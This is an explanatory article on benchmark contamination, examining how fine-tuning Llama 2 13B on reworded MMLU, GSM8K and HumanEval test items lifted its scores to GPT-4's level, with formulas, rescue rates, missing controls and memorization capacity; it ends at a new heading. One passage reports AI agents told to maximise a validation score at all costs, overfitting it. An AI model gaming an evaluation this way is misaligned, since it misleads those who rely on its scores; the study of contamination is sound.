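# Can a 13B language model reach unrealistic benchmark scores by training on leaked test questions?

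## Benchmarks, leaked test questions and what overfitting means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, and publish the percentage that each model answers correctly. A model can get a high score by solving the questions, or because its training data contained them and their answers. In the second case, the score overstates how well the model would do on new questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on reworded test questions, which raised its scores to the level of OpenAI's GPT-4.

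Published rankings of models by benchmark score influence deployment, funding and research agendas (Yang and Chen, 2026, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*). A public test can enter the training data by accident, because developers often gather training text before they know which tests they will use (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023, *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*).

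### Parameters, tokens and training

The parameters of a model are the numbers that training adjusts. The letter B after a figure stands for billions of parameters, so a 13B model has 13 billion. Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position in a text the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and training changes the parameters so that the token which really follows becomes more probable. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is the average over all N tokens of the negative logarithm of that probability:

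L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

If the training text contains a test question and its answer, training makes that answer more probable after that question. The loss falls whether the model has learned to solve the question or only to reproduce the answer.

Training usually runs in stages. Pretraining uses a huge, mostly unsorted collection of text, which for the 7B version of Llama 2 was 2 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of example requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) points out that people rarely use a model straight after pretraining, which is a practical reason to follow a leaked question through the later stages.

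An epoch is one pass through a training set. Fine-tuning on a small set can take many epochs, so the model trains on the same few thousand examples repeatedly. For instance, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models for 20 epochs in their main comparison and trained a 6B model for 100.

### Four benchmarks

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the basic recipe for a benchmark as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking models on the test set. Most of the evidence on contaminated models of around 13B parameters comes from four benchmarks.

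*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced **MMLU**, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options. One mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B. The model's choice is the letter to which it gives the highest probability, and blind guessing scores 25%. A zero-shot test shows the model only the question, while a few-shot test also includes some solved examples, up to five for MMLU. The original paper reports 14,079 test questions, but the version in general use has 14,042, of which 13,937 are distinct according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page. In 2020 the 13B version of GPT-3 scored 26.0%, barely above chance.

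**GSM8K** is a set of school arithmetic word problems. Cobbe and colleagues had human writers compose about 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and set aside 1,319 of them as the test. In one sample problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and divides them equally among 16 people. Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6 cookies each. Only the final number is scored, but writing out the steps helps the model find it. A 6B model fine-tuned to write the steps solved 20.6% of the problems, compared with 5.2% for one fine-tuned to give the number directly.

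**HumanEval** tests programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 tasks by hand, each with the opening of a Python function, a description of what it should do, and a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on the finished program. One easy task asks for a function that adds 1 to every element of a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. The score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the checks. If m out of n generated programs pass, the estimate for one task is

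pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. For k = 1 this reduces to m/n, and pass@1 for the whole benchmark is the average of that fraction over the 164 tasks. A 12B model that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned on code reached 28.8%.

**MATH** is harder. It contains 12,500 problems from secondary-school competitions, 5,000 of them reserved for testing (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. Two yellow marbles make one pair and two different colours make six, so the answer is 7. Each problem has a worked solution with a marked final answer, which a program compares with the model's. The 13B version of GPT-3 scored 3.0% with solved examples in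 the prompt.

These tests differ in how much of their content was already public when they were released. Students gathered the MMLU questions from free online sources, and many of the MATH competition problems are on a public website, so a model could train on some of this text even if its training data contained no copy of the benchmark. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid this, because their models trained on a large part of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already had solutions to many existing programming problems. They then released HumanEval on GitHub, where later models could train on it. The tests also differ in size, so one HumanEval task changes the score by 0.6 percentage points and one MMLU question changes it by less than 0.01.

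### Contamination, recall and the overfitting gap

Contamination means that training data contains a benchmark's test items or text that gives their answers away. A test item is a question and its reference answer. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) identifies a risk of contamination at every stage, from pretraining through fine-tuning to updates after release. The source material of a test can also leak. Zhou and colleagues mention BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, whose passages come word for word from web pages that may also be in a public training collection. A passage without its question and answer is a much weaker leak than a complete item, so a report of "overlap" is little help in judging a score unless it specifies what overlapped.

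Clean accuracy is the score the model would get if no test item had been in its training data, and recall means answering an item correctly because training supplied its answer. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) formalises this distinction by defining one expected score on the benchmark as it stands and another on an idealised set of questions that is as free of contamination as possible. Nobody can directly observe the second score for a released model. Outsiders often cannot check the training data either. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) found that only 9 of 30 models had enough published information for others to judge the overlap between training and test data.

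Controlled experiments avoid this problem by leaking only part of a test. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) split a test set randomly into two halves and added one half, with its answers, to the pretraining text of a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary training examples and compared its accuracy on the two halves. Because the split was random, a difference in accuracy shows that the model exploited what it had seen. The overfitting gap is this difference, calculated as accuracy on items seen in training minus accuracy on comparable unseen items. Before fine-tuning, Magar and Schwartz also measured how much better the model filled in blanks in the seen half. This measures memorization, and a model can memorize text without using it to answer correctly.

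Overfitting means that a model fits its training examples better than new ones of the same kind. It doesn't necessarily make the model worse at new questions. When Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6B model for 100 epochs on the GSM8K training problems, its loss on unseen problems soon began to rise as it became overconfident, but the percentage it solved on the first attempt kept increasing. Training on half of a test may also teach the model something useful for the other half, such as the answer format. Accuracy on the unseen half is then higher than clean accuracy, so the overfitting gap understates how much the leak has raised the score.

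### Tuning towards a test without training on it

Developers can also raise a model's score on a public test without training on any of its questions. They train several versions of the model with different settings, run each on the test, and keep the one that scores highest. The reported score is then too high, because that version scored highest partly by happening to suit those particular questions.

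Choosing a model's settings by its test score usually inflates that score only slightly. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect with 36,000 training runs on two image-type benchmarks and three language tasks. In each trial they trained 30 versions with random settings, then picked one by its test score and another by its score on separate validation data. Picking by test score raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark, and in 35 of 40 cases the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Training the same models directly on the test data gave 98.9 to 100% accuracy. The largest model had 142 million parameters, about a ninetieth of 13B, so the exact figures may not hold for a 13B model.

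One reason to expect the contrast to still carry over is the difference in how much information passes from the test to the model. Choosing one of 30 versions conveys at most log₂ 30, or about 5 bits, while the MMLU answer key holds about 28,000 bits, at 2 bits for each four-way choice. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this argument in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI agents that developed models by trial and error against a validation set. A fresh agent given only a 32-token description of the winning method, and no validation data, could largely reproduce the result. When they instead gave the first agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those gains disappeared when a new agent had to work from a short description.

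Testing many variants and reporting the best score can still decide a close ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private model variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 independent variants all had a true accuracy of 30% on the kind of problem in GSM8K, chance would move each score on its 1,319 items by about 1.3 points, and the best score would be about 2.5 points too high on average. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same items, which would reduce the advantage to about 2 points at the correlation of 0.40 that Yang and Chen measured on GSM8K in a family of 1.5B models. That is enough to overtake a close rival, but far too little to lift a 13B model from 30% to 90%.

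Some practices fall between selection and leakage. For example, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test, a developer may train a model on many multiple-choice questions from other sources. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not regard it as malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models. The model may really have become better at such questions, so the gain is not recall in the sense used here.

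### How far a leak can raise a score

A simple formula connects the size of a leak with the reported score:

S = a + c · r · (1 − a)

S is the reported score, a is the clean accuracy, c is the share of the test that leaked, and r is the chance that training on a leaked item lets the model answer it correctly when it would otherwise have missed it. All four are fractions between 0 and 1. On the share 1 − c that did not leak, accuracy is still a. On the leaked share, the model would have answered a fraction a correctly anyway, and recall adds a fraction r of the remaining 1 − a. Weighting each part by its share of the test gives S = (1 − c) · a + c · [a + r · (1 − a)], which simplifies to S = a + c · r · (1 − a).

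Suppose a model with a clean accuracy of 40% takes a test of 1,000 questions, of which 250 have leaked. Training on the leaked questions teaches the model to answer 80% of those it would have missed. It would have answered 100 of the 250 correctly anyway, and it learns 120 of the other 150. Its reported score therefore rises from 400 correct answers to 520, or from 40% to 52%. Its accuracy is 88% on the leaked questions and 40% on the rest, so the overfitting gap is 48 points. Multiplying that gap by the leaked share of the test, 25%, gives the 12-point rise in the total score.

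Under this formula, with c at one quarter, the model could score at most 55%, even if training taught it to answer every leaked question correctly. Even then, it could reach 86% only if at least 77% of the test had leaked, since (0.86 − 0.40) / 0.60 is about 0.77. A few leaked questions therefore cannot produce an unrealistic score by recall alone. Weak models have more to gain than strong ones because 1 − a is larger for them.

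The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the leaked items are about as hard for the model as the others, which random selection ensures in an experiment but nothing ensures on the internet. The second is that items already answered correctly stay correct, although further training can spoil them. If the training in the example also spoiled 40 of the 400 answers that were right before, the score would be 48%, and working backwards from it would give an r of 0.53 instead of 0.8. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to tests of methods for suppressing memorised answers, that opposite errors on individual questions can cancel in the average. It instead estimates how often the model solves each question over repeated attempts and compares that rate with a clean model's on the same question. Without such data, r is best read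 as a net figure, rescued answers minus spoiled ones.

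## The 13B experiment: Llama 2 trained on reworded test questions

In the formula S = a + c · r · (1 − a), the largest possible leak covers the whole test, so c equals 1. Yang and colleagues deliberately created this case. They had a strong language model reword the test items of MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, fine-tuned Llama models on the reworded items, and scored the models on the originals. They use the term "rephrased sample" for a test item that has been reworded or translated without changing its meaning.

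### Training data and scoring

For the two text benchmarks, the rewriting changed the word order and replaced words with synonyms. One GSM8K problem is about Janet, whose ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". She eats three of the eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the task is to calculate her daily earnings. In the rewritten version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" and the three eggs go into Janet's "morning meal". The numbers and the calculation are the same: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, which sell for $18. Developers commonly search their training data for strings of text that also occur in a test, but this method missed the reworded questions.

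Yang and colleagues made two reworded versions of MMLU, one changing both the questions and the answer options and the other changing only the questions. They made two more versions the same way, translating the text into Chinese instead of rewording it. For HumanEval, they rewrote the Python tasks with different names, coding style and implementations, and also translated the tasks into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. The three resulting HumanEval training sets were the rewritten Python, the C translation alone, and all five translations together.

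The experiment used the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 for MMLU and GSM8K. For HumanEval it used the same two sizes of CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 trained further on program code. Training on MMLU ran for 16 epochs, so each model saw about 225,000 questions, counting repeats. The paper doesn't give the number of epochs for the other two benchmarks. The project's read-me file, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, links to the dataset and training code, so other groups can repeat the runs.

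The "before" and "after" scores come from slightly different tests. Yang and colleagues describe the original models' scores as 5-shot and those of the models trained on rephrased samples as zero-shot. Their Llama 2 baselines match the scores in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) to the decimal, so they probably copied them from Meta's paper instead of rerunning the tests. The GSM8K score in that paper comes from a prompt with eight examples, not five. The CodeLlama baselines match almost as closely. *Code Llama* (2023) also lists 36.0% on HumanEval for the 13B model, and it lists 33.5% for the 7B model where Yang and colleagues give 32.9%, a difference of one task in 164.

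### Results beside GPT-4

The experiment compared the Llama models with GPT-4 as OpenAI first described it in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores of 86.4% on MMLU and 92.0% on GSM8K, both with five examples in the prompt, and 67.0% on HumanEval with none. The table shows the Llama models' scores in per cent, with GPT-4's in brackets.

| Benchmark (GPT-4) | Test material added in training | 7B | 13B |
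|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (86.4) | none | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| | question and options reworded | 82.0 | 85.9 |
| | question reworded, options unchanged | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| | question and options in Chinese | 74.3 | 80.9 |
| | question in Chinese, options unchanged | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| | the test itself | 100 | 100 |
| GSM8K (92.0) | none | 14.6 | 28.7 |
| | problems reworded | 86.7 | 95.3 |
| | the test itself | 100 | 100 |
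| HumanEval (67.0) | none | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| | Python reworded | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| | translated into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| | translated into five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |
| | the test itself | 100 | 100 |

When both the questions and the options were reworded, the 13B model finished half a point behind GPT-4 on MMLU, which is within the chance variation for a test of 14,042 questions. It was 3.3 points ahead on GSM8K and 14.1 points ahead on HumanEval. It was slightly behind the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from the same month as the experiment, on two of the three tests. *ChatGLM* (2024) lists that version at 84.7% on MMLU, 95.7% on GSM8K and 83.7% on HumanEval. "On par with GPT-4" is a fair description of the 13B model's scores against either version.

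GPT-4 had some help with its scores, because OpenAI had put part of the GSM8K training set into its pretraining data. Those are legitimate practice problems, not test items, but the Llama baselines may not have had the same advantage. Yang and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a quarter of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data.

Leaving the MMLU options unchanged raised the score by 4 points in English and by almost 13 in Chinese, probably because the options are enough to identify the question. Few other MMLU questions offer the same four answers, so a model that has learned which one is correct hardly needs the question. This would also explain why Chinese questions with unchanged options gave a higher score (93.7%) than reworded English questions with unchanged options (89.9%). The Chinese questions look nothing like the ones in the test, so the model probably learns to rely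 more on the options. The results with both the question and the options rewritten, 85.9% in English and 80.9% in Chinese, are therefore better evidence that a 13B model can carry an answer from one wording to another.

On HumanEval, the 13B model's gain depended on the programming language of the leaked solutions. Training on C solutions raised it from 59 solved tasks to 79, while training on rewritten Python raised it to 133. HumanEval requires a whole program rather than the single letter of a multiple-choice test, and a model trained on C must also translate the solution into Python. Training on five languages raised the total to 110 tasks, about GPT-4's level, although none of the five was Python. Yang and colleagues credit this to variety, because a model that sees the same function in several languages can learn that the versions are equivalent. But the five-language set also contains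 five times as many examples per task, so variety and repetition could both be responsible.

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried the translation idea on newer models and got a smaller effect. They trained Llama 3 8B for 36 epochs on translated MMLU test questions. Its score on the original English test rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after training on the Spanish version, 71.1% on the Chinese and only 65.3% on the German. Training on the English questions themselves gave 98.0%. An 8B model produced the translations, which Yao and colleagues describe as imperfect, and this may explain part of the shortfall. The experiment supports the claim that answers leak across languages, but none of the seven languages they tried brought Llama 3 8B up to GPT-4's score.

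### From scores to rescue rates

Because the whole test leaked, the formula reduces to S = a + r · (1 − a), and the two published scores give r, the rescue rate:

r = (S − a) / (1 − a)

On GSM8K, the original 13B model solved about 379 of the 1,319 problems and missed 940. After training on reworded problems, it solved about 1,257, a net gain of 878. Dividing that gain by the 940 missed problems gives an r of 0.93. The same calculation using accuracy gives (0.859 − 0.548) / 0.452, or 0.69, for MMLU with question and options reworded, and (0.811 − 0.360) / 0.640, or 0.70, for HumanEval in rewritten Python.

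The rescue rate, or the share of missed items that the model got right after training on the leak, was the same for HumanEval and MMLU. HumanEval rose by 45 points and MMLU by only 31 because MMLU's higher baseline left less room for improvement. Weaker leaks are also clearly visible in the rescue rate, which for the 13B model was 0.58 with MMLU fully translated into Chinese, 0.49 with HumanEval in five languages and 0.19 with HumanEval in C.

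At 7B, the rates were 0.67 for MMLU with both parts reworded, 0.84 for GSM8K and 0.52 for HumanEval in Python. Almost doubling the parameters therefore made little difference on MMLU, where the output is one letter, but a large difference on HumanEval, where the model had to produce a working program from a solution it had seen in another form. With the C translation, the rate was 19% of the missed tasks at both sizes. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that 13B is a threshold. The 7B model already matched the March GPT-4 on HumanEval and, with the options left unchanged, exceeded it on MMLU.

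A leak in real training data would rarely cover an entire test. Suppose that a third of MMLU leaked, with question and options reworded, and that training rescued the same share of missed items as in the experiment. The 13B model's score would then be

S = 0.548 + (1/3) · 0.69 · 0.452 ≈ 0.652

This 65.2% is an extrapolation, since Yang and colleagues never trained on part of a test. It assumes that the leaked third is a random selection, that the model trains on it as many times as in the experiment, and that its score on the other two thirds doesn't change. Touvron and colleagues reported 62.6% for the 34B version of Llama 2 and 68.9% for the 70B version. A 13B model with a third of the test in its training data would score between the two, which would seem plausible for a very good model of its generation.

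Matching GPT-4's scores would require far more leakage. Under the same assumptions, about 95% of GSM8K would have to leak for the 13B model to reach GPT-4's 92.0%, and about 69% of HumanEval for it to reach GPT-4's 67.0%. On MMLU, about 90% of the test would have to leak if the answer options were unchanged. If the options were reworded, the model would fall just short of GPT-4 even if the whole test leaked.

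The baseline a in these calculations is only approximately clean. Yang and colleagues point out that Meta found more than 10% of the MMLU test samples to be highly contaminated in Llama 2's training data. If this contamination raised the 54.8%, the true clean accuracy is lower and the rescue rate slightly higher than calculated here.

### The missing controls

The original model was tested with five examples in the prompt and the retrained model with none, but this is the lesser weakness. A model straight from pretraining usually benefits from examples, so the difference if anything favors the original model. More seriously, training on unrelated questions in the same format would probably have produced some of the gain, and Yang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

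Yang and colleagues also held out no test items, so the experiment can't measure an overfitting gap, the difference between the model's scores on questions it trained on and on new ones. The 13B model went from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, but it could in principle have become better at arithmetic word problems in general. A fresh exam would have settled this. They recommend such exams for evaluating models but didn't use one to test their own.

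Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Decontamination*, supply the missing comparison for the 7B version of Llama 2. They split MMLU and GSM8K each into two halves on which the original model was equally accurate, then trained it on one half in the original wording. The paper gives the training length as one epoch in one place and three in another. On GSM8K, the model solved 12.6% of the problems before training. Afterwards, it solved 40.1% of the seen half and 18.6% of the unseen half. On MMLU, its accuracy rose from 45.9% to 87.5% on seen questions and 53.6% on unseen ones, measured on a sample of the test.

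The overfitting gaps are thus 21.5 points on GSM8K and 33.9 on MMLU. Roughly a fifth of the improvement on seen items also appeared on unseen ones (6 of 27.5 points on GSM8K and about 8 of 42 on MMLU), which Zhu and colleagues attribute to training in the domain, for example practice in writing out reasoning steps. The rest depended on having seen the particular items.

If the 13B model gained about as much from practice with the format as the 7B model did, its clean accuracy after fine-tuning would have been around 62.5% on MMLU and 34.7% on GSM8K. The rescue rate would fall from 0.69 to 0.62 for MMLU and stay at 0.93 for GSM8K. These figures are extrapolated from a 7B model, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. Format practice would have to add almost 67 points on GSM8K to explain the result without recall, which is about eleven times the 6 points that Zhu and colleagues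 observed. Cobbe and colleagues' 6B model solved only about a fifth of the test after training on several times as many problems as the test contains.

Zhu and colleagues' result also shows that a leak of this kind does not always produce a very high score. Their 7B model trained on the exact wording of the leaked GSM8K problems and solved 40.1% of them, while Yang and colleagues' 7B model trained on reworded problems and solved 86.7%, even though the exact wording should have given the first model an advantage. The most obvious possible explanation is a difference in the number of repetitions, but the two papers are not enough to confirm this because Yang and colleagues do not report the number of GSM8K epochs.

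The other gap in the design is that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned only on rephrased samples. Test items therefore made up 100% of the tokens in the last stage of training, and they did not try smaller shares. In ordinary pretraining, a leaked question sits among trillions of unrelated tokens, and training continues after it appears. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compare six contamination studies, including their own, and mark the Yang study as lacking both a realistic mixture of training data and a test on held-out items.

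The main result still holds despite these limits. Training on rephrased samples alone lifted a 13B model to GPT-4's level on three benchmarks, so a developer who wanted such a score in 2023 could have had it. Yang and colleagues also rightly conclude that rewordings count as contamination and that removing exact matches does not make training data clean. They found rephrased samples in many of the public datasets they searched, but their training runs cannot show how much those samples raised anyone's score. A few reworded questions in a huge dataset have a smaller effect than in the experiment, because less of the test has leaked, the questions are repeated fewer times, and they make up a smaller share of the training data.

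### What "generalize" means here

*Catch me if you can!* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the post that introduced the model as Llama-rephraser, describes a 13B model as "smart enough to 'generalize' beyond such variations". The quotation marks around "generalize" are needed because the word normally means solving problems that were not in the training data. Llama-rephraser connected a test question with another version of the same question, which is a much smaller step.

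Benefiting from a Chinese version of an English question still takes more than reproducing a string of text, because the model has to store the answer in a form that depends at least partly on meaning. Yang and colleagues say that translation turns a test of knowledge into a translation task. The GSM8K problems require less. In the problem about Janet's ducks, the name, the four numbers and the order of events are identical in both versions. The model could produce the answer, 18, by recognising the problem, or it could have learned the chain of subtraction and multiplication and worked through it again. The score would be the same either way, but changing the number of eggs would have shown which it did. Yang and colleagues suspect that models trained on problems of a fixed pattern do badly on problems that don't fit it, but they did not test this.

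Yao and colleagues replaced the wrong options of each MMLU question with correct answers to other questions. This makes a question easier for anyone who understands it, since most of the new options are unrelated to its subject. The clean Llama 3 8B improved from 63.8% on the original test to 90.1% on the altered one. The version trained on the English test fell from 98.0% to 81.0%, and the one trained on the Chinese translation fell from 71.1% to 52.7%. Both had learned to treat certain answers as correct, and now all four options were correct answers to some question. Both contaminated models scored lower on the altered test than the model they started from, so the training had damaged an ability that the original benchmark score suggested it had improved.

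The pattern had exceptions. A second model, Qwen1.5 7B, scored 80.6% on the altered MMLU after training on the English test, slightly above its clean version's 77.6%. On MathQA, a multiple-choice arithmetic test, the contaminated versions of Llama 3 8B improved slightly on the altered questions and kept at least three quarters of their lead over the clean model. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because most of the options are bare numbers, which are hard to remember as correct without their question. A good score on such an altered test is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the problems.

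Zhu and colleagues tested the opposite direction, training a 7B model on MMLU questions in their original wording and testing it on versions reworded by GPT-4. Rewording lowered the model's accuracy on the half it had seen from 87.5% to 61.3%, much closer to the 53.6% on unseen questions than to the original score. Yang and colleagues' 7B model, trained on reworded questions and tested on the originals, scored 82.0%. The wording of a leaked question can therefore matter a lot or fairly little, and longer training is one possible reason it mattered less for Yang and colleagues' model.

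Some of the 26-point drop may not come from the leak. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) shows that rewording a question can change a model's answer in either direction, and warns that ordinary sensitivity to wording may look like contamination. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest how large this effect might be. When they reworded only the questions that a detector flagged as suspicious, the contaminated model lost 19% of its MMLU accuracy, while the released models Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini lost 3.6% and 6.7%. The released models' training data may also have contained some of the test, so the effect of wording alone could be even smaller.

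Training on rephrased test questions seems to leave a similar weakness in models that answer questions about images. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), models trained on paraphrased questions from the RealWorldQA benchmark scored higher on the original questions. Their scores dropped by 4 to 16 points on a version with altered content.

Spiesberger and colleagues found a case in which the gain extended to other questions. They fine-tuned the 7B model Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems. A semantic duplicate is worded differently from a test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the item. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and also on the half for which the model had seen no duplicates. It did not rise on a related benchmark, although Olmo 3 was close to guessing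 there and had little room to show an improvement. An experiment like Yang and colleagues' on MuSR would therefore have produced an impressive score with almost no recall of individual answers. Zhu and colleagues' results on held-out halves show that MMLU and GSM8K behave differently, at least at 7B. Neither paper makes this comparison for HumanEval, so it is unknown how much of the 45-point gain came from better programming.

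### Unrealistic for a 13B model in 2023

A benchmark score is unrealistic only relative to what comparable models could do at the time. By 2023, Meta had released Llama 2 in several sizes with the same training recipe. The 70B version, with more than five times as many parameters as the 13B, scored 68.9% on MMLU, 56.8% on GSM8K and 29.9% on HumanEval. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, 57.1% and 48.1%. A 13B model scoring 85.9%, 95.3% and 81.1% was far above everything near its size. GPT-4 was the only model in OpenAI's comparison with similar scores, so an informed reader would have suspected a leak from the scores alone.

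Small models improved quickly after that. In 2024, Yao and colleagues tested several released models on MMLU without examples in the prompt. Llama 2 7B scored 44.9%, while Qwen2 7B scored 69.1%, the 3.8B model Phi-3.5-mini 68.6% and the 9B model GLM-4 67.4%. All three newer models beat the 65.2% calculated earlier for a 13B Llama 2 with a third of the test in its training data. They also passed the check with altered options, where their scores rose by 18 to 20 points, as clean models' scores do. Memorised answers therefore probably do not explain most of the progress since Llama 2.

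*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows the same on mathematics much harder than GSM8K. It compares three versions of the 7B model Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on different data, on six demanding benchmarks, most of them in mathematics. The first version trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5%. The second trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six tests, and averaged 53.3%. The third trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.2%. On AIME 2024, an American invitational mathematics competition, the contaminated second version solved 40.0% of the problems and the third solved 62.5%.

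Anyone who had taken a high score as a sign of contamination would have accused the wrong model. "Clean" here refers to the fine-tuning data. Qwen2.5's pretraining data may have contained some of the same problems, but all three versions share that pretraining. The leak did have an effect, since the contaminated version beat the 1.2-million-example version on two of the six benchmarks and the small clean version by 10.8 points on average. We can see that effect only by comparing the contaminated version with the other two, and such versions usually aren't available for a released model.

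Spiesberger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that some difficult reasoning benchmarks were close to saturation even for smaller models, which means the models answer nearly every question correctly and the test can hardly distinguish them. In the formula, saturation raises a, the model's clean accuracy. The 2023 calculation worked because Llama 2's clean accuracy on MMLU was known to be near 55%, so a score of 85.9% meant the model had recalled about two thirds of the answers it would otherwise have missed. If nobody knows whether a new 13B model's clean accuracy is 60% or 85%, the same score could result from a large leak or from none.

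## Why the answers fit easily into a model of this size

Yang and colleagues' 13B model scored 100% on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval after training on the tests themselves, so it clearly had room for the answers, which take up very little space. At 2 bits per question, the MMLU answer key is 28,084 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes, about one page of plain text. GSM8K's 1,319 final answers come to 3.3 kilobytes at 20 bits each, which is enough for any whole number up to a million.

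By a common estimate, a language model can store 2 bits per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters could therefore store 26 billion bits, or 3.25 gigabytes, and the MMLU answer key would take up about a millionth of that.

Full solutions need more space. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) count about 1.4 million tokens in the MATH test set, using the tokenizer of the Qwen 3 models. Its vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so about 17 bits are enough to identify each one. Storing the test therefore takes at most about 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes, a thousandth of the estimated capacity. The true figure is lower, because a model that predicts ordinary text well only has to store the information it could not have predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate from runs with small models that without any leak the loss on MATH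 would level off at 3.594, or about 5.2 bits per token. At that rate, storing the test takes less than a megabyte.

### Measuring bits per parameter

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, a birth city, a university and a few similar facts. They drew nearly all of these facts at random, so a model could not work out one from another. The number of bits in a fact depends on how many values it can take. A birth city chosen from 200 is log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and all the facts about one person, excluding the name, total 47.6 bits. They used a model's loss on the words that state these facts to calculate how many bits it must have stored. Their models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best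 models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences that contained no facts. Each sequence was 64 tokens picked at random from 2,048, so it held exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that gives a sequence the probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits, and any saving on the original 704 bits must be information that training put into the parameters. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the training set, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 13B model would hold 5.85 gigabytes.

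The two estimates measure different things, which probably explains most of the difference between them. Morris and colleagues count every token, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also had to learn the surrounding sentences. Morris and colleagues also trained long enough to repeat even a set of 4 million sequences about 500 times. They describe their result as a lower bound, since training may not find the most compact way to store the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) still uses a range of 2 to 4 bits.

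The gigabyte figures above are extrapolations from much smaller models. The largest had 0.5 billion parameters in one measurement and about 20 million in the other. But even if a 13B model's capacity were a thousand times smaller than estimated, the MMLU answer key would fill only a thousandth of it.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token test on models that had finished pretraining and found that they could still memorize new data. This matters because both earlier experiments began with untrained models, while Llama 2 had already trained on 2 trillion tokens and might have had no capacity left. When they fine-tuned all 2.2 million parameters of a tiny model, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, about what Morris and colleagues measured in models trained from scratch. They also tested LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new parameters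 added to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. An adapter with 1.15 million parameters, added to the 1.5B model Qwen2.5, stored 98% of 1,600 random sequences. That is 1.1 million bits, or 39 times the size of the MMLU answer key, in an adapter less than a thousandth the size of the model.

### Recognising the question

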